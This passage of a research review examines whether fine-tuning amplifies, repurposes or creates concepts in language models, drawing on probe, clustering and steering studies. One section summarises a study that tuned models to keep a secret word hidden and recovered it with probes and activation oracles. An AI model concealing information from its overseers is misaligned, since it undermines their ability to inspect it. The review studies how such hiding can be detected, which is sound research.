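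Tam (2026) studied political slant in *The Amplifying Mirror*, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, each labeled with its author's party. A logistic probe on the last token at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation. The difference of means at that layer reached only 0.715, and Sadeghi and Becker found the same weakness with other concepts. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. If each party's probe scores follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 0.935 corresponds to an accuracy of about 86%, so the activations contained considerable information about party that was missing from the model's answers.

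Some of that may not be slant, because party labels also correlate with favourite topics and hashtags. If tweets by the same politician appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can also partly learn to recognize politicians. Tam suggests that the earliest layers, where the AUC was only 0.53 to 0.70, capture little beyond surface vocabulary. But in those layers the last token's vector contains little information from the other words, so these figures don't measure how well a probe could do from vocabulary alone.

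Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of vocabulary by giving the model no political text. Their prompts asked for a statement by a named US lawmaker, and the label was the lawmaker's position on a liberal-conservative scale that political scientists calculate from roll-call votes. They fitted a linear probe to each attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. Across 552 lawmakers, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation with the true positions of 0.854 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.846 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 in Vicuna-7b. Nonlinear probes did about as well (0.855, 0.838 and 0.872), so a single direction seems to capture most of what the nonlinear probes could read.

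Kim and colleagues also applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts that asked for text in the style of particular news outlets. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the average prediction of the 32 best heads correlated at 0.798 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. This makes it less likely that the probes only retrieve memorized facts about famous lawmakers. However, the study measured the slant a model adopts when a prompt names a source, which is different from detecting slant in text by an unknown author.

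Preferences between answers are harder to read. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, fitted probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, including versions that had only been pretrained. Accuracy peaked above 75% on Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked the answers, but reached only about 60% on HH-RLHF, which people labelled. To check that the models hadn't memorized the labels, the researchers also tested Llama 2, which was released four months before Nectar, and got 78.3% accuracy.

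They argue that 60% is close to the best possible score on HH-RLHF, because annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. That ceiling seems too low. If two annotators make independent errors and agree 63% of the time, each is right about 75% of the time, so a perfect detector would match one annotator's labels in about 75% of cases. The probe falls well short of that, but it does better than asking the models directly. Probes trained on 500 pairs scored between 57% and 62%, while five models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters scored between 47% and 51% when asked to judge the HH-RLHF pairs, which is no better than guessing.

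*Activations as Features* fitted a linear probe for essay quality to each attention head, using essays that people had graded for content, organization and other traits. The essays answered eight different questions, and each probe was tested on a question left out of its training. Agreement with the human graders was measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large disagreements more. The best heads averaged 0.654 in Qwen3-8B and 0.652 in Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier scoring system. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is unfair, because it chose the best head on the test essays. The models' input also included an instruction to evaluate the essay. Scores fell most when the researchers removed both this instruction and the essay question, so the models may have computed some of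 the judgement only because they were instructed to.

All three of Kim and colleagues' models and the one in Tam's study had already gone through instruction or chat tuning. Their results show that a concept can be readable before anyone tunes a model for it, which is what matters to the games company if it starts from a chat model. The GPT-2 result and the probes on pretrained models' preferences are stronger evidence that pretraining supplied the concept.

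### Models compared before and after tuning

Prakash and colleagues studied how tuning affects entity tracking, or keeping track of which object is where. The model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q, and so on for seven boxes, and then has to complete "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B with three tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was tuned on users' conversations with chatbots, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were tuned on arithmetic problems. The arithmetic training, which involved no boxes, improved entity tracking considerably.

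Prakash and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama-7B that do the tracking by running the model on each problem and on a scrambled version. They then replaced the signal from one attention head to another with its counterpart from the scrambled run, and kept the connections whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 heads remained. Some detect the queried box's position in the text, others pass that position to the last token, and a final group uses it to retrieve the object.

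The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in every model. They replaced the output of all other attention heads with its average and left the rest of each layer in place.

| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (not tuned) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
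| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. The original heads therefore still account for most of the performance after tuning, and in the arithmetic models they perform better than the full Llama-7B did.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave Llama-7B and a tuned model the same problem and copied the outputs of selected heads from the tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the tuned model's accuracy, and copying those of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. If tuning had created a new way of encoding the object, the later layers of Llama-7B could hardly have used it.

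These results are probably the best support for the view, but they don't fit it perfectly. The 72 heads account for less than half of the gain from arithmetic training. When the researchers repeated their search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly included the original ones. They report that the additional heads do the same jobs as the original ones, so the method of tracking has not changed. But tuning did more than strengthen the original heads. The training also didn't target entity tracking, so it put no direct pressure on the model to find a better method.

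*A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) compared how well probes detect five concepts in two base models and in the assistants tuned from them, Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b-instruct. Probes detected truthfulness, appropriateness and response quality better in the assistants. Detection of humour and creativity, which people had labelled in the same collection of conversations as quality, changed little. Developers train assistants to be truthful, appropriate and helpful, but seldom to be funny, so this pattern would be expected if tuning strengthens the concepts it targets and leaves the others alone.

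But von Rütte and colleagues fitted a new probe in each model, so their comparison can't show that the original direction got stronger. Each test set also had only 128 examples, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

For appropriateness, the researchers built the examples so that a response counts as appropriate if it complies with a harmless request or refuses a toxic one. The label depends on both the request and the response, just as aggression in the games company's chat depended on both rudeness and irony. A linear probe reached about 90% accuracy in the late layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, which means the model had combined the two into something a single direction can capture. Some of the improvement over the base model may therefore come from strengthening a concept the model already represented.

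A later comparison by Galatolo and Beloucif suggests that simple strengthening is less typical. On standard preference datasets, tuning increased the distance between the average activations of preferred and rejected responses by up to 40%. Probe accuracy hardly changed, rising slightly in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 and falling slightly in Llama 3.2. A larger distance without better accuracy suggests that the spread within each class also grew, or that the averages moved apart in a direction that does little to separate individual responses. Measured by separation d′, this is little or no amplification.

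On PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries, tuning had the opposite effect. The averages were clearly distinct in the pretrained model, but much closer or indistinguishable in the tuned version. Galatolo and Beloucif think this is because developers had tuned the models towards different preferences. If so, tuning strengthens a concept only when its training signal agrees with the annotations. Probe-tuning uses the annotations as its signal, so it shouldn't weaken the annotated concept, but it may weaken related distinctions that nobody labelled.

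Tuning can also change a model's behavior through small parameter changes, without strengthening a concept. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair and lowers that of the other. The average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21. The model's parameters barely changed (the cosine similarity between their values before and after was above 0.99), and the vectors that promote swearwords were intact. Small shifts across many layers had moved the activations so that they triggered those vectors less. The concept was there beforehand, as the view predicts, but tuning made the model act on it less often.

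### Backtracking, where tuning reused a direction

The clearest example of reuse comes from models tuned to reason step by step. These models often backtrack: they stop partway through a problem, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether this behaviour draws on anything already in the model before tuning. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same model that DeepSeek tuned on reasoning.

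The tuned model worked through 300 problems, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences where the tuned model backtracked. The researchers took the average layer-10 activation from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the average activation over all the reasoning texts. They did this separately for the base and tuned models, using the tuned model's texts for both. The two resulting directions had a cosine of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. The shared texts and labels probably explain part of the similarity, but they can't explain the next result.

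Ward and colleagues added each direction to a model's activations while it was writing. The base model's direction made the tuned model backtrack much more, about as much as the tuned model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction didn't work by directly making words such as "wait" more likely, because it had no significant positive effect on those words when the researchers passed it through the unembedding matrix. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", and under strong steering GPT-4o classified only about half of the sentences flagged by those keywords as backtracking.

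These results fit repurposing better than plain amplification. Under amplification, the direction would already have separated passages that lead to backtracking from other passages at least moderately well in the base model, and tuning would have increased that separation. But the direction was a poor probe for backtracking, since it was active throughout the text, including many places where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. The study offers no evidence that tuning widened the separation. Tuning did change the direction's effect on later layers, because adding the same direction produced backtracking in the tuned model but not in the base model. The direction may represent something more general, such as doubt about the current approach, which the base model uses in other ways and the tuned model uses to trigger backtracking.

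The base model may still have had a direction that predicts backtracking well, even though the one Ward and colleagues tested detected it poorly. They computed theirs from a difference of means. A discriminant or logistic probe on the same activations might have done much better, and tuning might have strengthened that direction too. They also suspect that theirs is only one of several directions involved, and they studied a single pair of models. They present the result mainly as proof that such reuse can happen.

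A search by AUC would have missed the backtracking direction, even though adding it to the tuned model's activations changed the model's behaviour more than any of the researchers' comparison directions did. Likewise, the direction that best matches the games company's moderator labels may not be the one that tuning uses.

### From tuning on outputs to tuning through a probe

Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from models tuned on their outputs, and this is the main limit of that evidence. Studies that tune through a probe, such as Obeso and colleagues' work on fabricated names and dates, are much rarer. The difference matters because tuning on outputs can leave a middle layer's representation unchanged and alter how later layers use it, as seems to have happened with backtracking. But when the company trains through a probe at layer 14, only the probe and the layers up to layer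 14 can change.

The training signal is also much more direct. If y is 1 for an aggressive message and 0 for a friendly one, and L is the usual logistic loss, then the gradient with respect to the activation the probe reads is

∂L/∂h = (p − y)w

Training pushes the activation along the probe's direction w until the probability p approaches the label, whether or not the untuned model represented aggression along that direction. This might amplify an existing direction more reliably than tuning on outputs does, but it might also force the lower layers to compute something the model would never have needed to generate text.

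One of Galatolo and Beloucif's experiments comes closer to probe-tuning. They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen 3 0.6B together with a classifier, using 500 labelled pairs. They compared this with a linear probe trained on the same pairs without changing the model. The adapters did slightly worse on HH-RLHF (56.5% against 57.7%) and clearly worse on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset (57.2% against 62.1%). The adapters may have overfitted to so few labels. They did much better on Nectar (85.5% against 75.3%). Tuning used something there that the linear probe had missed, but the accuracies don't show whether the adapters strengthened the probe's direction or found another one.

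## The view that tuning builds a representation that was missing

The opposing view is that tuning often gives a model distinctions it didn't have. The lower layers represent words and grammar much as before, while the upper layers reorganize around the distinctions in the training labels. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) made an early case for this in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, concluding that the upper layers of a tuned model reflect "task-specific knowledge which was not present in the base model". If the same is true of the games company's model, the original probe was detecting swearing and general hostility, and the model learned the moderators' notion of aggression only during tuning.

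### Clusters that appear after tuning

Durrani and colleagues tuned BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT, three older language models used mostly for classification. The tasks were to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, to detect hate speech, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers grouped each layer's activations without using labels, then checked what the members of each group had in common. They chose this method over probes because a probe may learn a distinction from its labels by itself.

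Each occurrence of a word starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters, measured by squared distance, until 600 remain. A cluster matches a human-defined concept, such as past-tense verbs, if at least 95% of its words belong to that concept. Taggers built on BERT assigned the parts of speech. A cluster counts as positive if at least 95% of its word occurrences come from sentences that people labelled positive.

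In untuned BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in a layer matched a part of speech. After tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the figure reached about 84%. After tuning on sentiment, the share fell below 5% in the final layers, where positive and negative clusters appeared instead. The untuned models had only neutral clusters. Tuning on hate speech also produced toxic clusters, but the sentence-pair task produced nothing comparable. The researchers suspect this is because their method groups only single words, so it can't detect a relation between two sentences.

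The part-of-speech result is weak evidence that tuning builds a missing representation, because Durrani and colleagues cite earlier findings that pretrained models represent grammar throughout their layers. The rise from 23% to 84% shows how thoroughly parts of speech came to dominate the activations. Sentiment is stronger evidence, because the matching clusters went from none to many.

Even there, tuning may have added fairly little. Adding a word from a toxic cluster to the start of a harmless sentence made the tuned ALBERT classify the sentence as toxic in up to 91.5% of cases. Tuning apparently linked certain words to a label, and the model probably already represented those words and their connotations.

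### What clustering misses

Clustering finds only the differences that dominate the distances between activations, so it could miss a sentiment direction that a probe would easily detect. Suppose each of BERT's 768 coordinates varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1, among words from sentences with the same sentiment. The squared distance between two such words then averages 2 × 768 = 1,536. If the averages for positive and negative words differ by 2.5 along one direction, a probe on that direction has a separation d′ of 2.5 and an AUC of 0.96. But the average squared distance between two words of opposite sentiment is only 2.5² = 6.25 larger, or 0.4%, so the algorithm merges them almost as readily as two words of the same sentiment.

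If tuning makes the gap ten times as large, the increase becomes 41%, and sentiment clusters would probably appear. Tuning would only have amplified a direction that a probe could already read, but the clusters would look like new knowledge. The problem may be worse in real models, because a few directions often account for much of the variance.

The clusters can't show whether untuned BERT had such a direction, but the sentiment neuron, which formed without any sentiment labels, makes it quite likely that it did. Comparing the clusters of the untuned and tuned models may also exaggerate how much tuning changed. Only 52% of BERT's clusters matched at the embedding layer (layer 0). Tuning usually changes that layer little, so some of the mismatch probably comes from small shifts that lead the algorithm to merge different clusters.

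Activations can also reorganize without the model learning the concept behind the labels. *Represented but misread* (2026) tuned models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a news text, some on correct labels and others on random ones. Random labels also reorganized the activations at the position where the model answers, but they barely changed the answers. The paper fitted a probe for authorship on the untuned model with news texts and applied it unchanged to 300 chats. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models tuned on correct labels, and almost none with those of the models tuned on random labels. The correct labels thus seem to have taught the models to use a distinction they already represented. A clustering study would need the same comparison with random labels before treating reorganized upper layers as evidence of a new concept.

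Other tools make the opposite error and miss features that tuning adds. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of the untuned and tuned models together, so that researchers can look for features that only one of them has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that a standard crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at once and uses them for what the models share, so it rarely selects features specific to tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that tuning mainly modulates existing capabilities. Much of that research used other methods, but a crosscoder that finds few new features adds little support for that conclusion.

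### Reasoning models and the order of their states

Some changes may be invisible in any single activation because they concern how activations follow one another. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared four models with versions tuned to reason step by step. They took one activation per sentence of each answer and compressed it to a shorter vector z. They then assumed that the model is always in one of a few hidden states, and that each state s has its own rule for getting from one sentence to the next:

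z₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Aₛzₜ + bₛ + noise

Fitting this to a model's answers gives the rule for each state, the most likely state at each sentence, and the probability of moving from one state to another.

Harrasse and colleagues fixed the number of states at five and used only grade-school maths problems that both the untuned and tuned versions had solved. Both versions of Qwen2.5-14B used all five states, but the untuned version stayed in a state for 2.9 sentences on average and the tuned one for 8.7. In a much smaller Qwen model, the average rose from 2.2 to 4.7 with tuning. In a separate test, shuffling the sentences within each answer removed most of this difference in both models, so most of it depends on sentence order.

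The researchers fitted the states separately for each version, so the five states in one may not be the same five as in the other. Applying the rules fitted on one version to the other is a better test of what carried over. The untuned models' rules fitted the tuned models' activations 25% less well than the tuned models' own rules did, and the loss in the other direction was 17%, so most of the predictive fit remained in both cases.

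The researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 reasoning texts and found that the effective number of states on one maths benchmark rose from 2 to 9 in the first quarter of training. They conclude that the structure is "not inherited from pretraining". This seems to conflict with their argument elsewhere that tuning through rewards "amplifies and stabilizes" what the model already had. Both could be true if the untuned model could already perform steps such as setting up a calculation or checking it, and tuning taught it when to move between them and how long to spend on each. But in the Llama training run, the model became less likely to stay in a state, so the run doesn't reproduce the longer stays in the main comparison.

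A simpler explanation may be that the longer stays come from the text itself, not from a different way of processing it. Each version was analysed on its own answers, and reasoning models often spend several sentences checking a single step. Ward and colleagues avoided this problem in their backtracking study by running the tuned model's texts through both models.

Harrasse and colleagues also tried to give the untuned models the new order without changing their weights. Every 20 tokens, they nudged the activation towards the state that would most likely come next in the tuned model. They tested this on problems that the untuned model had failed in all eight attempts. Given eight new attempts, the nudged models solved between 22% and 60% of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark. If the nudges caused this, the untuned models could already carry out the steps and mainly lacked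 the order.

However, the researchers compared these results with a success rate of zero, which the untuned models had only because of how the problems were chosen. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and eight new attempts without nudging will include at least one success about a third of the time. Only new attempts by the untuned models would show how much the nudges helped.

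### Secret words

A model tuned to keep a secret must learn something it could not have learned in pretraining. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B on a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and learned to give hints without naming it or to refuse to reveal it. They then fitted linear probes to identify from a model's activations which word it had, or whether it was the untuned model. The probes were more than 98% accurate in every condition, even when the copies were answering arithmetic questions. Guessing would be 17% accurate.

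This looks like a clear case of construction, though the probes may have learned to recognize the copies. Each word had only four copies, and activations from all of them appeared in both the training and test data, so any quirk that tuning left in a copy would reveal its word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this. They also trained probes on copies tuned one way and tested them on copies tuned another way, and report that the probes could still read the word in many of these conditions. This makes it less likely that the probes relied only on quirks of individual copies.

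Another of their experiments suggests that the tuned copies used the model's ordinary representation of the word. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle trained only on the untuned model's activations named the exact word in 93% of cases when copies trained to give hints were giving them. It still did well with these copies when the researchers replaced the hints, which could have given the word away, with fixed phrases such as "Okay, got it" that were the same for every word. It did worse with copies trained to refuse.

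The untuned model already represented "leaf" and could describe one. Tuning added the link between the game and that word, and the tendency not to say it. This gave an old representation a new role, which is closer to repurposing than to construction. The experiment also differs from probe-tuning in that each copy's secret is the same whatever the copy reads. Its probes therefore distinguish between models, whereas the games company's probe has to distinguish between messages.

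### Labels that would require something new

Arbitrary labels seem to be the surest way to force a model to build a new representation, because pretraining can't have taught them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tested this with relations such as place to continent. The researchers replaced each continent with an animal ("crab" for Europe, "zebra" for Asia) and tuned models to answer "crab" for Paris without explaining the code. They then asked the models about places that weren't in the tuning data.

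Across 11 models and 70 relations, tuning generalized better to new places or other subjects when a linear probe could read the original relation well before tuning. Changing which label stood for which answer, or replacing the animal labels with words from 13 other categories, made essentially no difference. The researchers also translated the tuned models' wrong labels back into answers, so "zebra" for Munich became "Asia". These wrong answers were more often among the linear probe's top predictions than among the untuned model's own top answers.

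Tuning therefore has little to build when a familiar group is given an arbitrary name. The model already groups European cities together, and only the link from that group to "crab" is new. The games company could rename its two classes "crab" and "zebra" without making the task much harder.

If a coin toss instead decided each city's label, the untuned model would have no matching distinction, but there would also be no rule to extend to new cities. Tuning could only make the model memorize the training examples, so the AUC on new cities would stay at about 0.5.

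Tuning most plausibly builds a new representation when the labels follow a consistent rule that is rare or absent in the pretraining text. Suppose players of the company's game have started calling weak teammates "lanterns". The untuned model represents lanterns and insults, but not the connection between them. After tuning teaches it the connection, the model can recognize the insult in new messages and perhaps distinguish it from talk about actual lanterns in the game.

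Such conventions don't require much information. Recording which of 200 slang words are insults takes only 200 bits, while 5,000 yes-or-no labels can contain up to 5,000. The limited information in a few thousand labels is therefore a better argument against learning a broad concept from scratch than against learning a local convention.

Some labels depend on facts the model lacks. The moderators might flag any message that reveals the real name of a player who has asked to stay anonymous. The untuned model can recognize names, but it has no information about which ones belong to those players. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) offers some evidence on how tuning adds such facts. When researchers tuned a model on new individuals, its attention patterns stayed fairly stable. Their experiments, including work with a simplified model of memory, suggest that tuning mostly changed the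 feed-forward parts of the layers, which can act as lookup tables. New facts may therefore rely on much the same mechanisms as old ones.

Learning such facts doesn't necessarily give the model a direction that separates them from everything else. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers tuned Pythia-70M, a very small model, until it had memorized a secret string. At every depth, a probe fitted to recognize text memorized during pretraining gave the string a score at or near 0.5, no better than guessing. When they taught the model five secrets, a probe fitted on four of them didn't recognize the fifth. But this training didn't reward the model for giving the secrets a common direction, whereas probe-tuning would push every name on the company's list along the same one. That might create a shared direction for the listed names, but it wouldn't let the model recognize a name added to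 the list after tuning.

The rule about a third jibe from the same sender is a stronger candidate for a representation that tuning builds, because a model tuned to keep that count could apply it to players it has never seen. But the untuned model may already represent jibes, their senders and their targets.

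## The view that a good probe score does not show the model has the concept

Both views so far use a probe on the untuned model to decide whether the model had the concept before tuning. Sceptics object that a probe can score well on a concept even if the model has never learned it or never uses it. If so, neither the games company's AUC of 0.86 nor a rise to 0.96 would show that there was a concept for tuning to amplify.

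### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe with enough weights and labelled examples may learn a task with little help from the model. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an older language model, for the part of speech of each word in sentences that people had annotated for grammar. They then made a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random. A word kept its tag wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always be a verb. ELMo can't have learned these pairings, so the probe has to memorize them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

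| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorizing.

Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because it made individual words easier to recognize. The same might be true of the games company's best layer.

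A control task only works if a probe could learn it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes control tasks as random labels for inputs. *What are They Thinking?* reports that random labels lowered its probes' accuracy to about 50% at every layer, which helps rule out leaks between training and test texts. But if a separate coin toss decides each text's label, no probe can predict the labels of new texts, however much it can memorize. Hewitt and Liang's task avoids this problem because the same words recur in new sentences with the same labels. Better evidence from *What are They Thinking?* is that a probe for ambition with only 40 parameters was still at least 75% accurate, since a probe that small can't learn much by itself.

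The games company could build a learnable control from 200 ordinary words, chosen at random but about as frequent as its players' insults. It would label as positive any message that contains one of these words. If a probe detects this meaningless category as well as it detects aggression, it may be detecting aggression from a memorized word list too.

Controls can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing position. One control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, which leaves that shortcut in place. The real probes outperform this control in all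 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

For the games company, the shortcut might be the type of match. Suppose half its messages come from ranked matches, where 40% are aggressive, and half from casual ones, where 10% are. A probe that detects only the type of match would get an AUC of 0.70. Shuffling the labels within each type would reveal this, whereas shuffling them across both types would lower the control's AUC to 0.5 and make the real probe look better than it is.

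Control tasks also have a weakness. A probe can memorize a tag for "dog" only if the activation reveals that the word is "dog", so low selectivity may mean that the model makes words easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) met this problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points less than on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's experiments had suggested the opposite. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also ask why memorization should count against a probe, since people memorize much of a language too. This seems a fair point about slang insults, which nobody can derive from a rule.

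### Measuring the effort as well as the score

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes using description length to measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. If Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, the description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to recover every label.

In the simpler of their two methods, Alice sends the first n₁ labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. The total is

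L = n₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

K is the number of classes, and the sum covers all the later labels. A label takes 0.15 bits to encode if the current probe gives it a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5, and 3.3 bits at 0.1.

Suppose the games company has 5,000 messages, half of them aggressive, and probes on two layers both end up needing 0.5 bits per label. At the first layer, the probe reaches that rate after 100 messages, for a total of 100 + 4,900 × 0.5 = 2,550 bits. At the second, it does no better than guessing, which takes 1 bit per label, until it has seen 2,500 messages, for a total of 2,500 + 2,500 × 0.5 = 3,750 bits. The final scores are the same, but the first layer has a much clearer structure for the probe to find.

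Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors (layer 0), the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. Yet the description length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. At layer 1, it was 515,000 bits for the random tags and 96,000 for the real ones. Across ten versions of the probe at layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length was always shorter for the real tags.

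A short description is therefore good evidence that the probe didn't learn most of the distinction itself, but it doesn't identify which regularity the probe found. If the moderators flag nearly every message that contains a swearword, their labels will have a short description even if the model represents swearing but has no broader notion of aggression.

### Why activations can't add information

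Pimentel and colleagues also make a more radical objection. Let S be a text, T its label and R the model's activations. The mutual information I(T; S) is the number of bits by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the label. The model computes R from S alone, and processing can lose information about the label but can't add any, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two texts produce exactly the same activations, an ideal observer could also recover the text from the activations. The activations then contain at least as much information as the text, and the two quantities must be equal.

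The same proof applies after tuning, so tuning can't add information about the label either. This is why the definition of construction limits the probe's complexity.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe reveals something about language but nothing about the model. They recommend using the most accurate probe, whatever its complexity, and comparing it with a baseline that sees each word without its context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty about a tag was 3.61 bits. This fell to 0.64 bits with a classifier that learned a vector for each word from the training data alone, 0.39 with ready-made fastText word vectors, and 0.23 with BERT's activations. Across eleven languages, BERT beat fastText in only five. On grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, BERT always did better, but never by more than about 12% of the total uncertainty.

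The usual reply is that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this but leave ease of extraction undefined. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. Choose a family V of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(T) be the lowest average cost in bits of predicting the label without the activations, and H_V(T | R) the lowest cost with them. The usable information is

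I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains everything in the original, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message adds a great deal of usable information, though no information in the ordinary sense. Computation can therefore create usable information, and a language model's layers may do much the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation encoding a label in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information but low usable information.

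In the earlier example of rudeness and irony, aggression depended on the combination of the two, and all four combinations were equally common. The total information about the label is 1 bit, and the usable information is 0 for a linear probe and 1 bit for a probe that can combine rudeness with irony. If tuning consolidates the two into one direction, the information usable by a linear probe rises from 0 to 1 bit while the total stays at 1 bit. In the company's main example, AUC rises from 0.86 to 0.96. If the classes are equally common and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this means that linearly usable information grows from about 0.33 to 0.63 bits per message.

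This answers the objection, but it makes the claim relative to a choice of probe. The claim that the model already had the concept becomes the claim that a linear probe could extract a third of a bit about it at layer 14. The best defence of linear probes is that the model's own components are partly linear too. The attention heads and feed-forward parts of later layers begin by multiplying a rescaled activation by a matrix of weights, so a linear probe can read roughly what they could pick up in one step.

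### What random features can do

A probe can sometimes read a concept from a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with its weights set at random. A simple probe on its activations, averaged over the tokens in each of 300 sentences, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. One likely reason is that even a random network gives different words different vectors, so the average preserves information about which words a sentence contains.

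*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why this problem grows with the size of the activations. Each random feature is an arbitrary curved function of the input. A weighted sum of enough of these features can approximate almost any smooth function, including whatever the researcher wants to read. The study covers simulations and vision models, not language models, but the mathematical argument is general.

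In the simulation, two hidden numbers determine each input. The researchers pass them through 256 random cosine waves and give the result to a small network, which never receives the two numbers directly. A linear probe on the untrained network recovers them almost perfectly once the network has about 100 features. Kutluozen and colleagues then reverse the task and predict the features f from the hidden numbers z:

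reverse R² = 1 − (variance of f that a linear function of z leaves unexplained) / (total variance of f)

This is only about 0.2 for the untrained network. The two numbers are easy to read, but most of the variation in the features comes from something else.

The researchers also trained the network so that a linear readout recovered the two numbers. With 1,024 features, the reverse R² rose to 0.78. When they added weight decay, which penalizes large weights, it reached 0.99. The readout was equally accurate in both cases. Their explanation for the difference is that the readout needs large weights to use a direction along which the features vary little. Weight decay discourages large weights, so training makes the features vary more along that direction instead.

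This resembles probe-tuning, because the training signal passes through a linear readout into the layers below. Before training, the network had learned nothing, yet a probe could already read the two numbers. Training then made them dominate the features. A readable direction can therefore grow stronger even when the network starts untrained, so the claim that tuning amplified something learned in pretraining needs separate evidence.

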